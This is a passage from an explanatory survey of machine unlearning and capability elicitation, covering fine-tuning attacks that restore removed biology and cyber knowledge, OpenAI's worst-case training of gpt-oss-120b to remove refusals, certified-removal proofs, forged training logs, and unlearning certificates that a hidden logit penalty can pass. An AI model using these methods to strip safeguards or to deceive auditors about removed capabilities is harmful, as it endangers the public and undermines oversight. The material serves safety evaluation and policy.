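Representation rerouting is the circuit-breaking method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with data filtering. ELM (erasure of language memory) looked nearly perfect before the attacks, but the best attack raised its score above that of the original model without an attack. TAR, which trains a model to resist tampering, resisted the attacks best, but its score for open-ended conversation had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12, so there was little useful ability left to recover.

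The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. Some attacks trained on biology papers, which could have taught the models a little. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted far longer training on biology papers, so new learning is unlikely to explain gains this fast.

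A developer that keeps its weights private may still want to run these attacks, because they give some warning about prompts that nobody has tried. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat all five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then supplied a prompt attack that most of the research team had never seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

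This is decent evidence that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can extract. But the sample is effectively smaller than 65, because 64 of the models are checkpoints from eight training runs that all started from the same Llama model. The rule also failed on the original model, where the best prompt attack reached 75 per cent and the best tampering attack reached 71, so fine-tuning does not set an upper limit on what prompts can extract.

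Che and colleagues also tried to predict each model's accuracy under the worst prompt attack from its results under four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks, and 0.83 when some of them altered activations or weights. This gain is modest, but it supports testing with several kinds of attack. A later toolkit, *TamperBench* (2026), combines many fine-tuning attacks and defences in one standard test that measures both harmful behaviour and general ability.

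### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI used fine-tuning elicitation before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

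For biology, they trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning and let it browse the web. The training data included public biology questions, such as the WMDP set, and protocols in which gpt-oss had to find errors that another OpenAI model had inserted. They also rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. One of the tests used 52 laboratory protocols that experts had written down from their own work, so the model could not look up the answers.

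Scores rose substantially on many biology tests, but for different reasons. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model beat an expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Much of that rise came only from removing the refusals. On finding errors in protocols, the trained model still did worse than experts despite its special training data. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat the company's o3 model by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with the biosecurity group SecureBio, the two models performed about equally.

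Cybersecurity training on 264 hacking puzzles raised the model's score on harder puzzles by less than the margin of error. The model solved none of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on good approaches, which the original model had already been extensively trained to overcome. Imitating a stronger model's solutions and choosing among several attempts added at most four points.

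The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the trained model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in either area. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The test supports this conclusion much better than a test of the released model would have, since that model refused many of the relevant requests. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, though an attacker might find replacements. The result could also become outdated, because people can still download the model after better training methods and stronger models to imitate become available.

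Some evaluators have since tested models in similar ways. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering the training data of protein models was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends adversarially fine-tuning models and then measuring their performance before any release.

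A different approach is to test the model without its safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided a variant of its new model that had no biological safeguards. Testing such a variant solves the problem of refusals, but doesn't show how much better the model could become with training on the task.

### Compared with internal probing

| | Internal probing | Fine-tuning elicitation |
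|---|---|---|
| Access | The model's activations | The weights, or an interface that allows fine-tuning |
| Cost | Labelled inputs and a little computing | Good training data, and anything from one training step to millions of dollars of computing |
| What a positive result shows | The activations carry information that the probe can read | The model can do the task after this training |
| What a negative result shows | This probe found nothing in this layer on these inputs | This training did not produce the capability |
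| Typical error | The probe learns the answers itself, or misses information in another form | The training teaches the task, or is too weak to bring the ability out |

Researchers have used both probing and fine-tuning on models of DNA and proteins whose developers left dangerous viruses out of the training data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers, and that common techniques can recover it. But these results may not show that the model had already learned the capability, because a probe can pick up knowledge of related biology and fine-tuning can teach the model what the filter removed.

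### Whether the training creates the capability

When facts are independent, testing a model on held-out questions largely rules out the possibility that training re-taught it the answers. This check doesn't work for capabilities. Programming problems, for example, share methods, so training on some of them improves performance on others, even in a model that began with no skill.

How much it matters whether training created a capability or uncovered an existing one depends on the decision. A developer about to release weights needs to know what an attacker could achieve, and the capability is equally dangerous in either case. But a claim that unlearning removed a capability is about what the weights held before the test, so someone checking that claim has to separate the two cases.

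Controls help identify why fine-tuning improves a model. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* fine-tuned Evo 2, a model of DNA, on 110 viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting unseen viral sequences. It also did better than a copy fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, so the improvement came from the human viruses and not just from extra training. This doesn't show that Evo 2 already contained the knowledge, since the fine-tuning data could have supplied it. Only a comparison with a model never exposed to that knowledge, given the same fine-tuning, can address whether it was already there.

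Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line at what a model could practically produce beforehand with a limited number of attempts. Their analysis explains why a large gain need not involve a new skill. Suppose that reinforcement learning maximises a reward $R$ while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model near its original probabilities $p_0$. At the optimum, the new probabilities $q$ of two answers satisfy

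$$\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\; e^{(R_a-R_b)/\beta}.$$

If answer $a$ gets one more unit of reward than $b$ and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of $a$ over $b$ by about 22,000, so an answer that almost never appeared can become common. However, this definition works poorly for models that have undergone unlearning. A suppressed answer may be too improbable to appear in any practical number of attempts, so restoring it would count as creating it, even if it had been in the weights all along.

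Another approach is to measure how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{final}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{final}$ is the trained model's average loss on new examples. Measured in bits, the sum is the amount of useful information that the model took from the training data.

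Suppose that two models start by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and both reach 0.5 bits by the end of 1,000 training examples. The first model's loss falls to 0.5 bits after three examples, so its EDL is 4.5 bits. The second improves steadily throughout training, so its EDL is about 750 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after training, but the first probably already knew the subject and only had to learn what kind of answer was expected.

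One example can be enough to show a model which task is wanted. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem", and a single sample answer settles which. This may be why one demonstration unlocked so much in the password experiments. *Bits That Count* measured the information needed in several families of models and found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less than teaching one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could achieve up to half the improvement of full fine-tuning.

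A low EDL means little unless performance also improves. Training on random labels, for example, gives an EDL of about zero because there is nothing to learn. Learning the answer format can also produce quick early gains, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. A model with strong related skills may need few examples to learn something new to it, which is another reason to compare it with a never-exposed model.

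### When the training is too weak

The opposite mistake is to train too little, or on poor data, and conclude that the model lacks the capability. An evaluator can check for this by giving the same training to a copy of the model from before unlearning. If that copy doesn't do well either, the training or the test is inadequate. Repeating the test with more training data also helps, because if the score is still rising, the training stopped too soon.

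A flat score is less informative than it looks. Donoway and colleagues describe a task that a model can do reliably only after seeing at least one example of each of $n$ separate concepts. If examples arrive at random, this takes an average of

$$n\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)$$

of them, or about 225 for 50 concepts. After 100 examples, the model would have met about 43 of the 50. On a task that needs all of them at once, it could still be failing nearly every time.

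## What a certificate of removal can promise

If training brings out a capability, that proves an attacker could reach it, but failed attempts don't prove that it is out of reach. For some simple models, a better option is to prove mathematically that the influence of particular training data is gone. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines what such a proof must establish and gives a method that achieves it for linear classifiers.

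### Certified removal for linear models

Let $A$ be a training procedure that involves some chance, $D$ the training data, $x$ the example to remove and $M$ the removal procedure. The removal is $\varepsilon$-certified if, for every dataset, every example in it and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(M(A(D), D, x) \in S)}{P(A(D \setminus x) \in S)} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

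The numerator is the probability that the updated model falls in $S$, and the denominator is the probability that a model retrained without $x$ does. When $\varepsilon$ is 0, the two distributions are identical. When it is 0.1, any outcome can be at most about 11 per cent more likely under one procedure than under the other. A looser version lets the probability exceed this bound by up to $\delta$.

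The bound holds for every set of models, so unlike a probe or benchmark score, it covers any test that someone might run on the weights, including relearning. Let $S$ be the set of models that regain a fact within ten steps of fine-tuning, and suppose that a tenth of the retrained models are in $S$. Then at most 11 per cent of the updated models are in $S$ if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and at most 27 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is 1.

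The method relies on the shape of the loss. A trained linear model sits at the lowest point of its loss, where the slopes from all the examples cancel out. Taking one example away leaves a slope, so Guo and colleagues fit a bowl to the remaining loss and jump to its lowest point:

$$w' = w + H^{-1}\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the removed example's contribution to the slope, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. With a squared-error loss, the quadratic approximation is exact and the removal is perfect. With logistic regression, the update misses the minimum slightly, and the error could reveal something about the removed example. To hide the error, the method adds a random term to the loss during initial training. It keeps a running bound on the error as removals accumulate, and retrains the model from scratch when the bound exceeds what the random term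 can hide.

In one experiment they trained linear classifiers to recognise scenes, using features from a network trained on public images. They could make more than 10,000 removals before they had to retrain if they accepted a drop in accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. Each removal took less than 1/250 of the computation needed to retrain.

Guo and colleagues also explain why it isn't enough for the updated weights to be close to the retrained ones. Suppose each input feature of a linear model appears in only one training example. The model gives a feature a non-zero weight only if it trained on the example containing that feature. A removal method could shrink the weight almost to zero, which would bring the model very close to the retrained one, but any non-zero weight would still show that the example was in the training data.

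### Why the proof does not reach language models

The proof needs a loss with a single lowest point. A language model's loss has many low points, and which one training finds depends on the starting weights and the order of the data. Guo and colleagues list such losses as unsupported, and Ren and colleagues still described them as a key barrier in 2026. The size of the matrix $H$ is another obstacle, because it has an entry for every pair of weights, or about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with 7 billion weights.

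The amount of data removed also matters. In the worst case, the error from removing $m$ of $n$ examples in one jump grows in proportion to $m^2/(n-m)$. This error shrinks as the dataset grows if only one example is removed, but if a fixed share is removed, it grows as fast as the loss itself, so the noise needed to hide it never becomes negligible. Removing a hazardous subject means removing a share of the data, as the biology filters in *Deep Ignorance* did.

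Some newer methods don't rely on the single lowest point. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) limits the size of the weights or of each update, then adds noise during further training, until the result could almost as easily have come from a model that never had the data. But *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) points out that a guarantee that holds for any starting weights must also hold for random ones. The unlearning procedure would then have to turn a random network into a model about as good as the unlearned one in the same number of steps, which amounts to training from scratch. So a method with this guarantee cannot be relied on to both perform well and take less computation than retraining. The paper argues that certified unlearning doesn't require so strong a guarantee, which leaves room for better methods.

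The methods that developers use on large language models come with no such guarantee. Most are local methods, which work mainly from the gradients of the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) places them outside certified unlearning and attributes some of their inconsistent results to path dependence, which means that their effect on a model depends on how it was trained beforehand.

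A certificate must meet a still higher standard when a developer publishes a new version after each removal, because outsiders can compare the versions. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore applies Guo and colleagues' criterion to the whole sequence of released models.

### What weights reveal about their history

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that an auditor checking a removal cannot use the final weights or a replay of the developer's training log to prove that the developer left particular data out.

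Each training step uses the average update over a batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. A developer who has trained on an unwanted record can therefore substitute another batch for every logged batch that contains it and present the edited log as an account of training without the record, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. Each step in the edited log passes a check to within a small tolerance, although the model's weights have not changed.

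Large batches make forging easier. If the updates from single examples have total variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $b$ independent examples lies more than $r$ from its expected value with probability at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,r^2}.$$

Two large batches from the same source therefore tend to have nearly the same average, so one is a good substitute for the other. The researchers tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew many random batches that left out a chosen image and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights after the forged step differed from the logged weights by about one part in a million on their distance measure. When they drew substitutes from only a sixtieth of the images, the error was still below 0.0001.

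Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it ran a particular algorithm, supported by evidence of the run. This applies to certified removal too, because its bound describes how a procedure behaves over many runs, and a single set of weights does not show which procedure produced it.

Later work makes forging look less practical. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that a verifier can easily detect existing forgeries, because the substitute updates differ too much from the originals. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) derives limits on the amount of data that can imitate a given update. *zkUnlearner* (2025) implements the suggestion to verify the procedure, using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it ran a computation without disclosing the data. It also adds defences against two known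 kinds of forging.

Forging is a more serious problem for privacy than for hazardous knowledge. The argument depends on the substitute batches coming from the same source as the originals, which is reasonable when someone removes one photograph among thousands, but not when a developer removes all of virology. The history of the weights also matters less for hazardous knowledge. If training on harmless text could have produced exactly these weights, the model is no more dangerous than one that was trained that way. Forging could still mislead an auditor about whether a baseline was ever exposed to the hazardous material, because that is a question about the model's history.

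### Removing data without removing the capability

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that even perfect removal of data would often fail to achieve what lawmakers want. A developer can delete documents from a training set and retrain, but the retrained model may still gain a hazardous capability by combining documents that are individually harmless. They point out that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and removing all of it would ruin the model for legitimate use.

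The image generator CommonCanvas shows how a model can produce what its developer left out. It was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, and on no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. But some of the licensed images were personal photographs in which the character appeared, and the model could still draw a close likeness of him. The usual standard for removal is a model retrained without the unwanted data, and CommonCanvas already met it.

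A user who already has most of a dangerous recipe may need only one harmless-looking detail from the model, or an explanation of a step. A certificate about training data covers neither this kind of help nor information that the user supplies in the prompt.

Bogen and colleagues therefore advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts rather than expect perfect results. They also doubted that the technical methods would improve much soon. That now looks too pessimistic about resistance to relearning, given the methods that Xiao, Sondej and their colleagues published in 2026. But better methods do not determine which documents make up a dangerous subject. "Reasonable" is also hard to apply to weapons without specifying what kind of attacker, and how much effort, the safeguard has to withstand.

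### When the right answer fails the test

Without a proof, developers usually measure how closely an unlearned model matches a retrained one. Yang and Yeung tested this approach on nine open models with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each, which gave 45 cases. In each case, they taught one model eight invented facts, four to forget later and four to keep. They trained a second, never-exposed model the same way but without the facts to forget. They then made 820 unlearned models with several methods.

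The common test compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, using questions worded as they were in the training and unlearning data. Yang and Yeung took the models that did well on this test and reworded the questions. On average, the models' loss on the facts they were meant to forget was 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), which makes an answer about 17 times as probable. The test had therefore favored models that kept some of the knowledge.

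Methods that train against particular wordings mostly suppress those wordings. Between 77 and 87 per cent of the models made this way failed a test with reworded questions. With methods that edited weights more directly, the forgetting extended to new wordings, but these methods did more harm to the facts the model was supposed to keep.

Yang and Yeung also tried a certificate with three conditions:

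- The model shows no significant leftover knowledge on reworded questions.
- Its loss on the retained facts is at most 0.5 nats.
- After it relearns the forgotten facts, its predictions on retained facts and ordinary text differ from the original model's by at most 0.5 nats. This is meant to detect lasting damage.

Only 3 of the 820 unlearned models passed. Yang and Yeung then applied the same certificate to the never-exposed models, and only 1 of 45 passed, so a regulator using it would have rejected almost every real success. Of those 45 models, 43 met the leftover-knowledge condition, but only 11 met the limit on retained facts and only 7 met the limit after relearning. The thresholds were at fault, since even the original models, which had learned the retained facts and lost none of them, met the limit on those facts in only 4 cases.

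They then reset the thresholds around the never-exposed model's scores, with a tolerance based on how much those scores changed when they retrained it. Under the new thresholds, 38 unlearned models passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. But 29 of the 38 came from the Qwen family, whose scores varied the most between retraining runs. When they applied the smallest tolerance to every family, only 4 passed. A noisy baseline makes a certificate easier to obtain, so whoever issues one should report how many times they retrained the baseline and how much its scores varied.

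Even with well-chosen thresholds, a model can pass output-only checks while keeping all its knowledge. Yang and Yeung took the original models and subtracted 10 from the scores of the tokens in the answers meant to be forgotten. The models then passed all the output-only checks in 12 of the 45 cases. Suppose an answer is one token long and has a probability of 99 per cent. Subtracting 10 from its score cuts this to about 0.45 per cent, a loss of 5.4 nats. If the never-exposed model happens to have a similar loss, the two look alike from their outputs.

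The 12 cases don't give a reliable success rate because they cluster in a few model families. The researchers used the same penalty everywhere, and someone who adjusted it for each fact could presumably do better. Output tests cannot rule out such a penalty, but a relearning test or inspecting the model's internals would expose it.

### Seventy orderings where 400 are needed

The test for leftover knowledge has a limit that depends only on counting. It compares the forgotten facts with controls, invented facts that no model ever learned. For each fact, the researchers measure how far the model's loss has moved from its level before any of this training, then rank forgotten facts and controls together by that change. If the model still knows the forgotten facts, they should cluster at the low end.

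With four forgotten facts and four controls, there are

$$\binom{8}{4} = 70$$

ways to divide the eight ranks between the two groups. If the model knows none of the facts, all 70 are equally likely. Even the most extreme result, with the forgotten facts in the four lowest places, therefore has a one-in-70 chance of arising by luck, or 0.014. That would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level if there were only one model to test.

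In most cases there were 20. Testing many models gives luck more chances, so the researchers used a standard correction under which the strongest result must reach 0.05/20, or one in 400. For $m$ forgotten facts, $n$ controls, $K$ models and significance level $\alpha$, the test can reject a model only if

$$\binom{m+n}{m} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

Because 70 is less than 400, the test cannot reject any model, even one that recites all four answers. The table shows how this changes with the number of controls, given four forgotten facts and 20 models.

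| Controls | Orderings | Smallest possible p-value | Can the test reject a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 0.0143 | No |
| 7 | 330 | 0.0030 | No |
| 8 | 495 | 0.0020 | Yes |
| 16 | 4,845 | 0.0002 | Yes |

The test rejected none of the 820 unlearned models with four controls, but rejected 498 with 16. The extra controls take very little compute because the researchers only run the models on them and never train on them.

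With enough controls, the test can reject a model, but it may still miss a small amount of leftover knowledge. Of the 322 models that passed the test with 16 controls, only 28 per cent were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent to it. A certificate therefore needs to show that the model is equivalent to a never-exposed one within a stated tolerance, not just that the test found no difference between them.

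Poorly matched controls cause the opposite error. On TOFU, the test rejected all 16 unlearned models with every seed. The retrained model, which had never seen the authors to be forgotten, could still partly guess the facts about them, with a loss of 0.5 to 2 nats. The controls had a loss of about 8 nats, so an unlearned model could match them only by predicting those facts worse than the retrained model did.

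### Removal and protection

A developer who says that a dangerous capability is gone could be making either of two claims. A removal claim is about what the model still holds, and means that the model relearns the subject no faster than one that was never exposed to it. A protection claim is about what an attacker can do, and means that recovering the capability takes more resources than a stated limit.

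For a removal claim, let $N_a$ be the amount of training that attack $a$ needs to bring a model to a chosen score. The claim is that, for every attack in the test,

$$N_a(\text{unlearned}) \ge (1-\tau)\,N_a(\text{never exposed}),$$

where the tolerance $\tau$ reflects how much never-exposed models differ among themselves. The two models should also have similar general ability, since a damaged model can be slow to learn anything. The RMU model in the Wikipedia experiment fails clearly, since it relearned biology from about 15 per cent as much text as the weakly filtered model needed.

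A protection claim needs five entries:

$$(D,\; C,\; W,\; T,\; s).$$

A certificate of removal can claim that no attacker limited to data $D$, computing power $C$ and weight access $W$ can raise the model's score on the target task $T$ to the failure threshold $s$. One successful attack within those limits refutes the claim. Failed attacks support it only to the extent that they were competent, because the best score elicited in testing is only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

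Neither claim implies the other. A model that was never trained on a subject satisfies the removal claim by definition, but an attacker may be able to teach it the subject for less than $100. Conversely, a model that still stores everything may be well protected if users can reach it only through a closely monitored interface.

### The protein models as a worked example

The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained without viral proteins shows how much depends on each entry. Suppose that its developer claims protection against an attacker with the following budget:

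- **Data:** the 434,907 viral sequences that the researchers used for fine-tuning.
- **Computing:** $100 of time on H100 chips, at $4 an hour.
- **Access:** the full weights.
- **Target task:** filling in missing amino acids in viral proteins.
- **Failure threshold:** the accuracy of the unfiltered model of the same size.

The claim is false, because recovery cost between $47 and $79. If the claim specified a computing budget of $40, it would be consistent with the evidence, since the model had not recovered by the preceding checkpoint. But the evidence would support it only weakly, because the researchers used one set of training choices and were not looking for the cheapest attack.

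If only the target task changes, to predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, the $40 claim is also false. The model recovered on that task after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs of training, or roughly $16 to $23 at the same prices. The threshold for recovery is also debatable, because the researchers averaged over 45 sets of laboratory measurements, while an attacker interested in one virus would care about the result for that virus. When fine-tuning ended, the average had recovered, but some sets still fell short of the unfiltered model by up to 0.136 in rank correlation.

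The claim changes most if the attacker lacks the viral sequences. Training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed less than two-thirds of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. The claim might hold against such an attacker even with a computing budget far above $100, because more computing does not supply the missing sequences. Nobody has established how far above, because the test covered only one kind of training and a limited set of measurements.

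An attacker seems to need sequences from the viral family of interest, but not from every virus. When the researchers left one large family, the retroviruses, out of the fine-tuning data, recovery on the other viruses was about as hard as before. In models whose developers had filtered out only some viral families, the damage was mostly limited to those families.

Most of these protein sequences are public, however, so a claim that assumes the attacker lacks them applies to few real attackers. The assumption could be more realistic for laboratory knowledge, where collecting the data may cost far more than the computing. A protection claim that doesn't account for the data can therefore greatly overstate or understate the protection.

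### Open weights, fine-tuning services and prompts

The access entry determines what a budget should count and whether the developer can still respond to an attack.

| Access | What the attacker controls | What the budget should count | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Everything, including weights, precision and sampling | Data, computing and skill | Almost nothing after release |
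| Fine-tuning service | The training examples, and some settings | Training tokens, jobs and accounts | Screen data, test the tuned model, reapply unlearning, refuse service |
| Prompts only | The text of each request | Requests, and information supplied in them | Filter requests and answers, limit use, change the model |

An attacker with open weights has no deadline, and a compute budget that looks large on the day of release becomes easier to meet as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. It is therefore better for a certificate to state that budget in operations than in dollars, and to give the date of the strongest attack tested. Bogen and colleagues note that an open-weight model cannot enforce the filters around it by itself, so those filters don't help.

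An attacker using a fine-tuning service can train the model only in ways the developer accepts. Screening the training data for hazardous text is not enough, because fine-tuning on school mathematics or small samples of ordinary text has restored unlearned knowledge. The developer can do better by testing each tuned model before the customer uses it. A protection claim should then rest on the results of attacks made through the service itself, with its usual checks in place.

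When people can use a model only through prompts, suppressing its dangerous capability can be enough to satisfy a protection claim, provided that the tests allow for many attempts and for prompts that contain relevant facts. The claim no longer holds if someone steals the weights. A developer that wants the claim to cover theft has to test the model as if the weights were open.

### Budgets in frameworks and law

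It is not clear that any developer framework, technical standard or regulator in 2026 sets a budget with all five entries. The policy documents that Bogen and colleagues discuss mostly describe the harm and the person who might cause it. A now-rescinded US executive order addressed models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use weapons of mass destruction. Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act also refers to lower barriers to entry. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as they quote it, defines high risk by whether a model would help an expert create a new threat or help someone with basic training create any threat. None of these passages states how much data or computing an attacker may use to modify the model before using it.

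OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b came closer, because it specified the computing power, the access, the tasks and the threshold. It was weakest on data, because OpenAI did not restore the documents it had filtered out. These assumptions applied to one test and are not a standard that later models have to meet.

A regulator setting such budgets would have the most trouble choosing the failure threshold. Maiwald and colleagues used the unfiltered model's score because it was available, and they say that no benchmark yet connects scores like theirs to biological risk. An attacker might be able to cause harm after recovering much less than the full score, or might still be unable to after recovering all of it. Until someone measures that connection, a protection claim can describe only the effort needed to restore a test score.
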